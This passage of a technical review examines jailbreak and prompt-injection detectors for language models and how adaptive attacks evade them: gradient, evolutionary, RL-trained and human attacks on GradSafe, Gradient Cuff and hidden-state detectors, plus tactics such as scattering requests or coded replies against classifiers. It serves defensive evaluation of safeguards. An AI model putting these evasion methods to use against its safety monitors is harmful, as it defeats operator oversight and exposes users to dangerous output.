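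The filters still gave some protection. The two studies also aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 windowed filter rejected about 9 percent of harmless instructions, while Boreiko and colleagues set theirs to reject only 0.1 percent. When they tightened the token-pair filter to reject 5 percent of ordinary text, the best attack could hardly exceed a 25 percent success rate on Llama 2 7B. So at the false positive rate researchers usually allow a jailbreak detector, even this simple filter made the model, already hard to attack, considerably harder.

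### Detecting fluent attacks in 2026

Other attack programs avoid gibberish by choosing tokens that are both useful to the attack and probable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested whether detectors can still find the resulting suffixes. They collected 1,012 attacks from five programs and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with about the same range of perplexity as the fluent attacks. On six models, whole-prompt perplexity had an area under the ROC curve between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing. They had chosen the harmless prompts to produce this result, so it shows only that perplexity fails when harmless traffic is equally improbable.

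Their own detector uses entropy, which is high when the model considers many next tokens plausible and low when it is nearly sure of one. It compares the entropy at each user token with the usual level in the operator's fixed instructions, then keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + current deviation)

If the deviations are 1, −2, 1, 1 and 1, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the total can't fall below zero. A single unusual word has little effect, but a long run of slightly raised entropy triggers the detector. The new detector's area under the ROC curve was between 0.82 and 0.91. The best windowed perplexity filter for each model scored between 0.77 and 0.91 and beat the new detector on Vicuna-7B.

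Keeping a running total mattered more than switching to entropy. On Llama 2 7B, a running total of each token's improbability, the quantity behind perplexity, scored 0.918, compared with 0.878 for entropy. Fluent attacks therefore still leave a statistical trace, even when their average perplexity is ordinary. None of the attacks targeted the new detector, though some GCG suffixes had been optimized against Llama Guard, a separate classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues accept that attackers may try to keep the entropy shift small, so their detector is in roughly the same position as the perplexity filter before attacks were optimized for low perplexity.

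### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) is the broadest test of search against text defences. It tested ten defences against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as an email, that a model reads while doing a task for a user. It tested two more against jailbreaks. All four kinds of search it used repeatedly propose candidates, score them and use the best to propose more.

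| Kind of search | Source of new candidates | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Token swaps, as in GCG | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model trained on the scores of its own attempts | 4 |
| Evolutionary search | A language model that rewrites selected earlier attempts | 8 |
| People | Competitors who saw how the system responded | 8 |

One study broke most of the defences it targeted more than 90 percent of the time, with almost no use of gradients. In its reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Over five rounds, it tried a prompt, received the reply and a score, and revised the prompt. The study used many such sessions to train the model further. Against one defence, the early attempts all failed, so a search that stopped then would have made the defence look robust. A few later attempts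 partly worked, and training quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

Four of the 12 defenses were separately trained detectors. The evolutionary search received the detector's verdict and, where possible, its confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the search succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against three of the detectors and 71 percent against the fourth, PIGuard. But adding PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74 to 39 percent. With GPT-5 Mini as the protected model, success against the four detectors ranged from 49 to 81 percent, so the model's own resistance made a large difference to the success rate.

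Human attackers did even better than the evolutionary search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and compared the two on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one competitor succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75 percent. The effort wasn't equal, because hundreds of people could attack the same target while the search had one run of up to 800 queries. But the results do show that whenever the search failed, there was a working attack it hadn't found.

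None of the 12 defences was geometry-based. The closest in method was MELON, which runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same suspicious action in both runs. Attackers succeeded against it 95 percent of the time with text that made the model act differently in the two runs. *Gradient Cuff* also compares several runs, but its attacker needs a prompt that gets the same response in all of them. The study is strong evidence that attackers can search text effectively without gradients, but it did not directly test whether they would find a jailbreak with a flat refusal loss.

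### Better optimizers

Gradient search has also improved. GCG normally follows one suffix for 500 steps. Xiao and colleagues used the same total for ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising suffixes for another 50 steps each. They also selected suffixes partly by how well they worked on the hardest requests. The success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 43.7 to 78.7 percent, with no change to how GCG proposes swaps. They didn't test a detector, but the result shows that a single long search can miss many successful attacks.

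AI agents now design optimizers. *Claudini* (2026) describes a coding agent that starts with 33 published attacks and their results, writes a new algorithm, tests it and repeats. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the best published method made the classifier output "safe" 48 percent of the time, and the agent's best algorithm did so 80 percent of the time. The attack only had to fool the classifier and did not also have to jailbreak a second model. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the agent's best algorithm succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier method after automatic tuning.

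Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known techniques. An agent that began with only GCG did much worse, even with internet access. In one exercise, the algorithms had to find 15 tokens that would make a model produce ten random tokens. An instruction to repeat the ten tokens would work, but only one of the agents tested found this. Automated search can evidently produce very good solutions of one kind while missing another kind that a person would try first.

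Agents can also search over whole strategies. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks, receives success rates and explanations from three judge models, and keeps or reverses each edit based on the score. Such a loop could include a detector's verdict in the score, even if the detector has no usable gradient.

### What a failed gradient attack can show

The clearest evidence comes from Limbach and colleagues, who ran different attacks on the same defences. They trained a language model to write jailbreaks by comparing prompts that led to more harmful replies with prompts that led to less harmful ones. This attack required only the target's replies. The table shows attack success on 60 requests to Llama 3 8B, with 512 attempts per request. The three hardened versions were trained further to resist jailbreaks, and the last row adds a separate detector to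 one of them.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | GCG | Best other existing attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Circuit Breakers with a detector | not applicable | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The Circuit Breakers version would have seemed almost unbreakable if tested with GCG alone. The true success rates are lower than those in the table because the attacker was trained on scores from the same automatic judge that scored the replies. The estimated rates fell when a person checked a sample of replies, especially for Circuit Breakers, but Limbach and colleagues still found that training had made the attacker considerably stronger. Nasr and colleagues reported that a reinforcement learning attack had a 100 percent success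 rate against Circuit Breakers.

A failed gradient attack therefore shows that one optimizer, with one objective and one budget, found no prompt that met both conditions. That is useful to an operator whose attackers have no better method, but it doesn't show that no such prompt exists. The case for a real conflict between the two conditions is stronger if random search, a trained attacker and experienced people also fail, particularly if they can see the detector's score.

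Researchers could also adapt the 2023 test, which uses problems with known solutions, to geometry-based detectors. They could train a model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as bicycles, unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. After confirming that prompts with the phrase get stable answers and pass the detector, they would run the attack without revealing the phrase. An attack that finds neither the phrase nor another solution is too weak to test the detector. If an attack succeeds on bicycles but repeatedly fails on harmful requests, the requests themselves are a more likely cause than the difficulty of searching text.

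## What adaptive attacks on text detectors have shown so far

Adaptive attacks have defeated *GradSafe* and badly weakened *Gradient Cuff* on one of two models. Two newer detectors, which use hidden states instead of the loss, reportedly withstood adaptive attacks, but only their developers ran those tests, and the attacks look weak.

### Gradient Cuff

Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks, PAIR, TAP and GCG, to *Gradient Cuff*. In PAIR and TAP, a language model rewrites the request until a judge deems the attack successful. In the adaptive versions, the attacker receives a fixed refusal sentence whenever the detector rejects a prompt. Adaptive GCG, a white-box attack, searches for a suffix that makes the model begin a compliant reply to both the prompt and noisy copies of it, which should lower the gradient norm.

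Adaptive GCG hardly changed the share of prompts that the detector or the model refused, which went from 0.988 to 0.986 on Llama 2 and from 0.892 to 0.880 on Vicuna. Adaptive TAP lowered this share from 0.950 to 0.898 on Llama 2 and made almost no difference on Vicuna. Adaptive PAIR did not lower it on Llama 2 but cut it from 0.694 to 0.356 on Vicuna.

The attacker who saw only replies therefore did the most damage, while the one who knew the detector's design gained about one percentage point. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs that a gradient attack is failing for technical reasons. The comparison isn't exact, because PAIR can reword the whole request, while GCG can only change a suffix.

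PAIR can find prompts with low gradient norms without any information about those norms. The adaptive version stops only when a prompt passes the detector and the judge accepts the reply, so it selects for prompts that stay stable under noise. In the static tests, PAIR ran five parallel conversations of up to 12 rounds each, or up to 60 prompts per request. If the adaptive version kept these settings, its search was small compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed their evolutionary search.

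About 64 percent of the adaptive PAIR prompts on Vicuna got past *Gradient Cuff* and drew a reply without a refusal phrase. The true evasion success rate is probably lower, since some of those replies may have been harmless. *Gradient Cuff* refused more of these prompts than other defences did. Its refusal rate was 91 percent higher than SmoothLLM's and 82 percent higher than a perplexity filter's, so both of those defences refused just under 20 percent. In a similar test, PAIR succeeded only 4 percent of the time against Lin and colleagues' detector, which searches for noise that restores a refusal.

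### How strong was adaptive GCG?

Adaptive GCG flattened the loss somewhat. On Vicuna, it lowered the median gradient norm from 875.83 to 636.38, which corresponds to about four of the ten noisy copies flipping instead of seven or eight. The lower median is still far above the threshold of 131.19. On Llama 2, the median fell from 1013.24 to 929.72, so more than eight copies still flipped.

The attack was meant to make the model comply with every noisy copy of a prompt, but it failed to do so and also failed to evade the detector. Hu and colleagues explain that a suffix is much harder to find when it has to work on many versions of a prompt. That could reflect a real conflict between success and stability, but their published algorithm has three features that would weaken the attack even without such a conflict.

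First, the printed attack uses noise about fifty times larger than the detector's. The detector's noise moves each token embedding by about 1.28, but the printed attack leaves out the noise scale of 0.02, so it moves each embedding by about 64. Noise that large would probably destroy most of the information in the prompt, so no suffix could make the model comply reliably. The attacker would be attempting this impossible task instead of the much easier one of passing the detector.

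The second is the choice of token swaps. The printed algorithm uses the noisy copies to shortlist swaps, but picks from the shortlist by loss on the undisturbed prompt alone. It can therefore choose a swap that stops working under noise over one that keeps working.

Finally, the algorithm draws ten random vectors once and reuses them throughout the search, whereas the detector draws its own. A suffix can therefore overfit to the algorithm's vectors. A similar problem made one of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke look stronger than it was.

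The printed algorithm may not match the experiment. The paper's text describes an attack that also minimizes the loss on the noisy copies, and the fall in gradient norms suggests that the noise was small enough to give the attack some guidance. The code that produced the results would show which noise scale was used. If it was the printed one, the test provides almost no evidence about whether an attacker can flatten the loss at the scale the detector measures. If it was 0.02, the test is fairer but still limited, because Hu and colleagues report only one configuration, without longer searches, restarts or different weights on the noisy copies.

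### Gradient Cuff in other hands

Two other groups have tested *Gradient Cuff* on static attacks, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), ran *Gradient Cuff* against ten attacks. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.647 on Llama 2, 0.668 on Vicuna, 0.600 on Mistral 7B and 0.432 on Llama 3 8B, where it did worse than guessing. In a separate test by the same group, it caught 90 percent of GCG prompts with 5 percent false positives, which implies an area of at least 0.85. But their main comparison gives only 0.570 for GCG on Llama 2. The two tests used different harmless prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

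*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector on Llama 3 8B with six attacks. The detector let through only 7.7 percent of the attack prompts, but wrongly blocked many harmless ones in several collections. A detector that blocks too much can look robust, so its developers' adaptive results need to be read together with their low false positive rate of 2 to 3 percent. Others may not be able to reproduce that rate on different prompts.

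### GradSafe

Zhang and colleagues attacked *GradSafe* by adding its score to GCG's objective. They set each detector's threshold to give 5 percent false positives on 200 harmless prompts, then tested the detector on 500 harmless prompts and 500 adaptive jailbreaks.

On Llama 2, 57 percent of the attacks jailbroke the model and the detector flagged 12 percent of all attacks, for an evasion success rate of 0.50. Even if every flagged prompt was a successful jailbreak, 45 percent of the attacks succeeded undetected. On Vicuna, 81 percent succeeded and the detector flagged none.

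The result on Llama 2 is more informative. In another test in the same paper, apparently on the same model, *GradSafe* caught 71 percent of plain GCG prompts, so the adaptive attack removed most of its ability to detect jailbreaks. On Vicuna, *GradSafe* was already weak against static attacks. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.601 for plain GCG and averaged 0.380 over ten static attacks, which is worse than guessing. In the *SelfGrader* tests on Llama 3 8B, *GradSafe* missed 78 percent of static GCG prompts. The detector seems to work mainly on Llama 2, the model for which Xie and colleagues built it.

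This is the clearest break of a detector based on loss geometry. The attacker had to differentiate a gradient a second time, but that didn't protect *GradSafe*. The attack also shows that a jailbreak can succeed without the gradient direction that *GradSafe* checks for, though it doesn't show the same for steepness.

Evading *GradSafe* may have made the attacks less effective at jailbreaking the models. They succeeded less often than the attacks on three other detectors in the same comparison. On Llama 2, the success rate was 57 percent, compared with 62 to 81 percent for the other three. Zhang and colleagues don't compare this with the same attack without the evasion term, so the difference could also come from the choice of weight.

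### Hidden-state detectors in the same comparison

The three other detectors use hidden states. HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt's hidden states align with a refusal direction. SaP checks whether the hidden state at one layer lies inside a learned safe region. HSF attaches a small classifier to the last layer. On Llama 2, evasion success was 0.78 against HiddenDetect, 0.62 against SaP and 0.48 against HSF. On Vicuna, it was at least 0.90 against all three.

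Zhang and colleagues say these detectors failed because they rely on a fixed layer or group of layers, which leaves the attacker free to change the rest. But reading more layers isn't enough by itself, since HiddenDetect used 14 of Llama 2's 32 layers in their main experiments and still failed.

Their own detector, MTK, uses every layer and replaces distances with ranks. It has 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful. At each layer, it sorts them by their distance from the prompt under test and records the average position of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest references are all harmless, and 105.5 if 100 harmful references come before all ten. MTK then runs an anomaly detector, trained on harmless prompts, on the sequence of averages.

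The same kind of attack evaded MTK with a success rate of 0.17 on Llama 2 and 0.13 on Vicuna. MTK could well be harder to evade than the other detectors, because a jailbreak has to resemble harmless prompts at every layer, including early ones where the words of the harmful request still dominate the hidden state. The attacker also has no useful gradient for the ranks.

But the comparison favours MTK, because the attacker minimized only a substitute for its score, based on average distances, while for each of the other four detectors it minimized the actual score or something very close to it. The attacker could have used MTK's true ranks to choose among GCG's candidates, much as Boreiko and colleagues did with a perplexity filter, but Zhang and colleagues used only the smooth substitutes.

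Even their strongest substitute seems to have had little effect on the detector, since putting more weight on evasion didn't consistently lower detection. The true positive rates at the nine weights range from 0.71 to 0.95, and all match multiples of 1/21 to two decimal places, so each may come from only 21 prompts. If so, the rate of 0.76 behind the main Llama 2 result would be 16 out of 21, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.89.

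Zhang and colleagues accept that a future attack could keep a jailbreak's hidden states among those of harmless prompts throughout the network. In their experiments, three simple attempts to do this failed.

### JBShield and the detector that followed it

The jailbreak detector JBShield passed its developers' adaptive test but failed a later one. It gives each prompt two scores based on hidden states, one for toxicity and one for resemblance to a known type of jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are high. Its developers reported that adaptive GCG attacks never succeeded on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) point out that the developers didn't describe in detail the loss used in those attacks. Derya and Sunar built a three-stage attack of their own on the same model.

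The first version only pushed the hidden state away from refusal. It produced suffixes for 98 of 100 harmful requests, but the detector flagged nearly all of them, and only six evaded it and got a harmful answer. The second version only lowered the toxicity score, and half of its 94 suffixes succeeded. The third combined the two goals, and 53.4 percent of its 88 suffixes succeeded. The second and third versions each succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests, so the third had a higher percentage only because it produced fewer suffixes.

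The second version is evidence against the argument that evasion weakens an attack. Its objective included lowering the detector's score but not jailbreaking the model, yet it got harmful answers to almost half of the requests. This is plausibly because the model uses similar information to decide whether to refuse, so changes that lower the detector's score also make a refusal less likely. The same could happen with any detector that relies on the model's own judgment of harm.

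Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. RTV compares these numbers with their usual values for harmless prompts and for plain harmful requests, accounting for how much each number varies and which ones vary together. It flags a prompt that is far from both groups. A plain harmful request passes, presumably because the model will refuse it anyway.

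RTV caught all 164 jailbreaks from the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attempt succeeded on 7 percent of requests and took an average of 514.5 search steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. Most requests ran to the limit of 600 steps, so the factor of 13 depends partly on that limit. Per successful jailbreak, the attack on RTV took about 7,400 steps, roughly 100 times the 74 needed against JBShield.

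They attribute the result to a conflict between suppressing refusal, which requires moving the hidden state away from the refusal direction, and looking harmless, which supposedly requires the opposite. This explanation doesn't fit their definitions. The refusal direction points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, so moving away from refusal means moving towards harmless prompts. The goals would clash only if the attack went too far, or if a change at one layer had unwanted effects at another. Their measurements support the second possibility. At layer 18, where the attack on JBShield acted, the jailbreaks lay between harmful and harmless prompts, but by layer 32 they had moved back towards the harmful ones.

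The attack on RTV may also have been faulty. As printed, its evasion term shrinks as a prompt gets farther from harmless ones, so minimizing it makes the prompt easier to detect. In a pilot that tried five weights on this term, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term hinders the attack. At that weight, the term is about 0.014 for a typical harmless prompt and 0.002 for a typical jailbreak, while the refusal term for a single layer can range from −1 to 1. Unless the formula is a misprint, the attack did little more than suppress refusals, repeating until a prompt happened to pass the detector.

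The results on static attacks give another reason to doubt the 7 percent figure. RTV missed 12 percent of plain GCG prompts, 28 percent of AutoDAN prompts and 42 percent of PAIR prompts, with 50 prompts in each test, though these rates don't show how many of the missed prompts got harmful answers. An attacker who knew about RTV would have good reason to start from PAIR, but Derya and Sunar tried only variants of GCG as adaptive attacks. They also note that other researchers have bypassed similar detectors based on raw hidden states, though by attacking the embeddings instead of the text.

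### A detector with bounded sensitivity

A detector could also resist attack if small changes to its input provably had little effect on its output. Thapliyal (2026) tries this in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, with a small network that processes a prompt one token at a time and updates an internal state. The network does not use the refusal loss.

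In the simplest case, the network's state is one number. At each token, the network multiplies it by a fixed factor and adds the new input. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most 0.01. With a factor of 0.9, old changes fade, and their total effect on the state never exceeds 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Old changes grow if the factor is 1.1, and the effect can reach about 44 after 64 tokens. The contraction constraint keeps the factor, or its equivalent for a larger state, below 1. The verdict is certified if the largest possible effect is too small to change it.

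Thapliyal proves this for a small linear classifier of toxic comments. The constraint raised the share of certified comments from 41 to 59 percent, for changes of up to 0.0001 to each number in the embedding. A typical one-letter typo changes the embedding by more than that, and the proof doesn't cover the larger network that detects jailbreaks.

That network withstood one adaptive attack but failed against two others. The first attack made continuous changes to the embeddings of 20 plain harmful requests, with the total change limited to 0.5. It lowered the average score only from 3.681 to 3.675, still far above the threshold of 0. The other two attacks swapped whole tokens in 30 plain requests, for up to ten steps. An attacker who could only query the score evaded the detector on 93.3 percent of these requests, and one who used gradients evaded it on all 30.

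Continuous attacks are usually stronger, but this one was limited to changes much smaller than those that replacing a single token could make. A test in embedding space is hard only if the attacker is allowed to move the input at least as far as rewording would.

Neither token attack evaded the detector when the harmful request was inside a longer template, such as a role-play. Thapliyal suggests that templates spread the harmful signal over many tokens. However, in the paper's analysis, the template's words added little to the score or lowered it, so the attacks may have failed because ten swaps were too few. The experiments also measured only whether the attacks evaded the detector. The detector takes its embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small model without safety training, so there were no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome.

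### Comparing the tests

The table lists the main results of adaptive attacks. For *Gradient Cuff*, the outcome is the share of prompts refused before and after the attacker adapted, so a lower second number is better for the attacker. For the other detectors, the outcome is the attacker's success.

| Detector | Signal | Attacker | Outcome | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Cuff* | Refusal loss under noise | White-box GCG | Llama 2: 0.988 to 0.986; Vicuna: 0.892 to 0.880 | Its developers |
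| *Gradient Cuff* | Refusal loss under noise | TAP, sees replies | Llama 2: 0.950 to 0.898; Vicuna: 0.570 to 0.562 | Its developers |
| *Gradient Cuff* | Refusal loss under noise | PAIR, sees replies | Llama 2: 0.770 to 0.778; Vicuna: 0.694 to 0.356 | Its developers |
| *GradSafe* | Direction of weight gradients | White-box GCG | Evasion success 0.50 on Llama 2, 0.81 on Vicuna | MTK's developers |
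| HiddenDetect | Alignment with refusal direction | White-box GCG | Evasion success 0.78 and 0.90 | MTK's developers |
| SaP | Safe region at one layer | White-box GCG | Evasion success 0.62 and 0.92 | MTK's developers |
| HSF | Classifier on last layer | White-box GCG | Evasion success 0.48 and 0.90 | MTK's developers |
| MTK | Ranks of harmless neighbours at every layer | White-box GCG | Evasion success 0.17 and 0.13 | Its developers |
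| JBShield | Toxicity and jailbreak scores | White-box variant of GCG | 53% of suffixes succeed on Llama 3 8B | RTV's developers |
| RTV | Refusal direction at three layers | White-box variant of GCG | 7% of requests succeed on Llama 3 8B | Its developers |
| Contraction-constrained detector | Token embeddings | Token swaps, by score or gradient | 93% and 100% of plain requests evade; none in templates | Its developer |

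MTK and RTV withstood attacks in tests by their own developers, while researchers with a rival detector to promote broke *GradSafe*, HiddenDetect, SaP, HSF and JBShield. Both groups had an incentive to get these results. Thapliyal is an exception, having published attacks that defeated the paper's own detector. The successful attacks are still stronger evidence than the failed ones, since an attack may fail only because it was poorly designed.

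Most of the attacks in these tests were versions of GCG. None used a trained attacker, an evolutionary search or human competitors, which Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the 12 defences they tested. PAIR and TAP are the nearest equivalents, and PAIR was more effective against *Gradient Cuff* than GCG was.

The protected models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Llama 3, date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems most people now use. *Gradient Cuff* could do better on a model with stronger safety training, since it depends on the model's refusals. After adaptive PAIR, the combined refusal rate was 0.778 on Llama 2, which refuses readily, and 0.356 on Vicuna, which doesn't. This difference is consistent with the view that such a detector is only as robust as the model it protects, but two models are too few to establish the cause.

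## What an evadable detector is still worth

Every detector tested so far let some adaptive attacks through. Whether that counts as failure depends on the standard. Researchers who study attacks usually ask whether any evasion exists, since one is enough to refute a claim of robustness. An operator may care more about how hard an evasion is to find and whether many attackers would make the effort.

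Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, acknowledge the view that a system of safeguards might be secure enough even if each one stops attacks only with some probability. They doubt it because current defences for language models rely on ad hoc methods whose security nobody can quantify. Parts of the question can still be answered with arithmetic.

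### Repeated attempts

Suppose 5 percent of successful jailbreaks fall below the detector's threshold. If an attacker produces 60 successful jailbreaks independently, the chance that at least one escapes detection is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 0.5 percent fall below the threshold, the attacker needs about 600 for the same chance, which is ten times the work, but a program can write thousands of prompts.

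The calculation changes if the attempts aren't independent. If the 5 percent consists of a few harmful requests that always pass while the rest never do, an attacker who wants an answer to one of the rest gains nothing by trying again. But an attacker who learns from each rejection does better than the formula predicts, as adaptive PAIR did against *Gradient Cuff* on Vicuna.

An attacker may also need to evade the detector only once, because a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in some field, can be reused and shared.

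### Rare attacks and common false alarms

If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a million prompts contain 100 jailbreaks and 999,900 harmless prompts. A detector that catches 90 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless prompts raises 90 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. The table shows how the result depends on the false positive rate at 90 percent detection.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
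|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

Detection wouldn't stay at 90 percent, because a threshold that flags fewer harmless prompts also misses more jailbreaks. The lower false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. Hu and colleagues tested *Gradient Cuff* on 100 harmless prompts, far too few to tell a rate of 0.05 percent from zero. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.05 percent, an operator would need to test about 6,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

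False alarms also affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 5 percent of ordinary instructions, then tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. *Gradient Cuff* flagged 12 percent of these.

Zhang and colleagues then added sensitive prompts, labelled harmless, to the data used to set up each detector. The table shows the results before and after this change. Its detection rates are for GCG prompts. SelfDefend uses a second language model as a judge.

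| Detector | False alarms on sensitive prompts | Detection | False alarms after the change | Detection after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Cuff* | 12% | 90% | 8% | 85% |
| *GradSafe* | 9% | 71% | 8% | 67% |
| HSF | 32% | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| SaP | 3% | 73% | 1% | 41% |
| SelfDefend | 55% | 99% | 26% | 99% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 95% | 2% | 81% |

Most of the detectors raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, flagged only 2 percent of the sensitive prompts and caught 95 percent of the jailbreaks. But its reference set already included 200 sensitive prompts from the collection used in the test, which gave it an advantage over the others before the change.

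### Running costs

*Gradient Cuff* needs up to 110 model calls per prompt, 10 for the sampling step and 100 for the noise step. On Vicuna, Hu and colleagues measured an average of 4.59 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.41 seconds without a defence. Peak memory rose from 26 to 42 gigabytes. A perplexity filter took 0.44 seconds and used no extra memory.

The 110 calls take only about 11 times as long as one because the graphics processor runs them in parallel. A busy service may already use that capacity to answer other users, in which case the real load would be closer to 110 times that of one call. Prompts that fail the sampling step need only ten calls, which took 0.97 seconds on Llama 2 instead of 0.42. But the model mostly refuses those prompts, and harmless prompts, which make up nearly all the traffic, go through both steps.

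The operator may well use more computation than the attacker. An operator who ran *Gradient Cuff* on a million prompts a day would have to generate about 110 million replies daily, roughly four times as many as an entire GCG search against the detector requires.

False alarms also lower the model's test scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Vicuna scored 46.2 percent with *Gradient Cuff* and 48.7 percent with the perplexity filter. *Gradient Cuff* leaves accepted prompts unchanged, so any drop in score comes from questions it wrongly rejects. SmoothLLM, which alters every prompt, reduced the score to 30.3 percent.

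### Combining detectors

An operator can avoid most of the computation by running a fast test first and sending only suspicious prompts to the slower one. If 5 percent of prompts went on to *Gradient Cuff*, the average time on Vicuna would be about 0.62 seconds plus the time for the fast test.

False alarms also fall if the operator rejects only prompts that fail both tests. If each test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, both tests flag only 0.25 percent, or about 2,500 per million. But an attacker then has to evade only one test. If each test independently catches 90 percent of jailbreaks, the combination catches 81 percent. The test that takes less compute therefore needs a low threshold for flagging prompts, so that few jailbreaks get past it.

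The operator could instead reject any prompt that fails either test. Two independent tests that each miss 10 percent of jailbreaks would together miss only 1 percent. But false positives would rise to almost 10 percent, and every accepted prompt would have to go through both tests.

These figures change if the detectors make the same mistakes. Keenan and colleagues suggest their weight-perturbation method as a complement to hidden-state detectors because an attacker who makes the hidden states look normal may not make the losses move normally. They tested it mainly on backdoors, so its value as a second test for jailbreaks is unknown.

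Detectors that use different signals can complement each other against static attacks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran existing jailbreak methods on 417 harmful requests against several filters, including *GradSafe*. With Llama 3.1 8B as the protected model, *GradSafe* caught 97 percent of prompts from AdvPrompter, in which a trained model writes fluent suffixes. It caught none from CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task. InjecGuard, a classifier trained to recognize prompt injections, caught 17 percent of the AdvPrompter prompts and all of the CodeChameleon prompts. Nearly every method they tried could be detected by at least one filter, but the attackers hadn't optimized against the filters.

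Detectors did much worse against adaptive attacks on images. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors that Carlini and Wagner also broke that year, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The attack always targeted whichever detector gave the highest score. The average distortion needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still invisible.

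He and colleagues blame transfer, meaning that an image made to evade one detector often evades another. The table shows how often this happened.

| Attack made to evade | Evades the network that reads the image | Evades the network that reads inner layers | Evades the typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that reads the image | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Network that reads inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
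| Typicality test | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Transfer only partly explains why the typicality test added little to the other two detectors, because images made to evade that test usually failed against the others. An attacker who optimized against all three still succeeded with little extra distortion. An attacker can therefore evade several detectors at once even when attacks made for one of them usually fail against the rest.

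Detectors designed to work together did only slightly better. He and colleagues also attacked a system that compares the classifier's predictions for an image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. On MNIST, evading the whole system required 23 percent more distortion than evading the colour reduction alone. Each added detector might hinder text attackers more than image attackers, since token searches have struggled with several objectives at once, but nobody has measured this for a combination that includes a loss-geometry test.

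### A deployed system

Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with a layered system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's hidden states at each token and smooths the result over successive tokens. The model has already computed the hidden states, so this takes almost no extra computation.
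2. If the score passes a threshold, a smaller Claude model trained as a classifier reads the prompt and the reply together. This happened for about 5.5 percent of the traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights and stops the reply if the result is too high.

The system uses no loss geometry. It also judges the content of the reply, while *Gradient Cuff* only searches replies for refusal phrases. An earlier version had separate classifiers for prompts and replies. Attackers evaded it by scattering a request through harmless material or having the model answer in coded language. These tactics are easier to recognize when one classifier sees both the prompt and the reply. They can also make the model less capable, as two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

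Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than the scores of two classifiers. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe and a classifier together stopped more jailbreaks than two classifiers did. These attacks were static, so the test in which people attacked the live systems for prize money is more informative. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, meaning jailbreaks that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

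| System | Computation relative to the first | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
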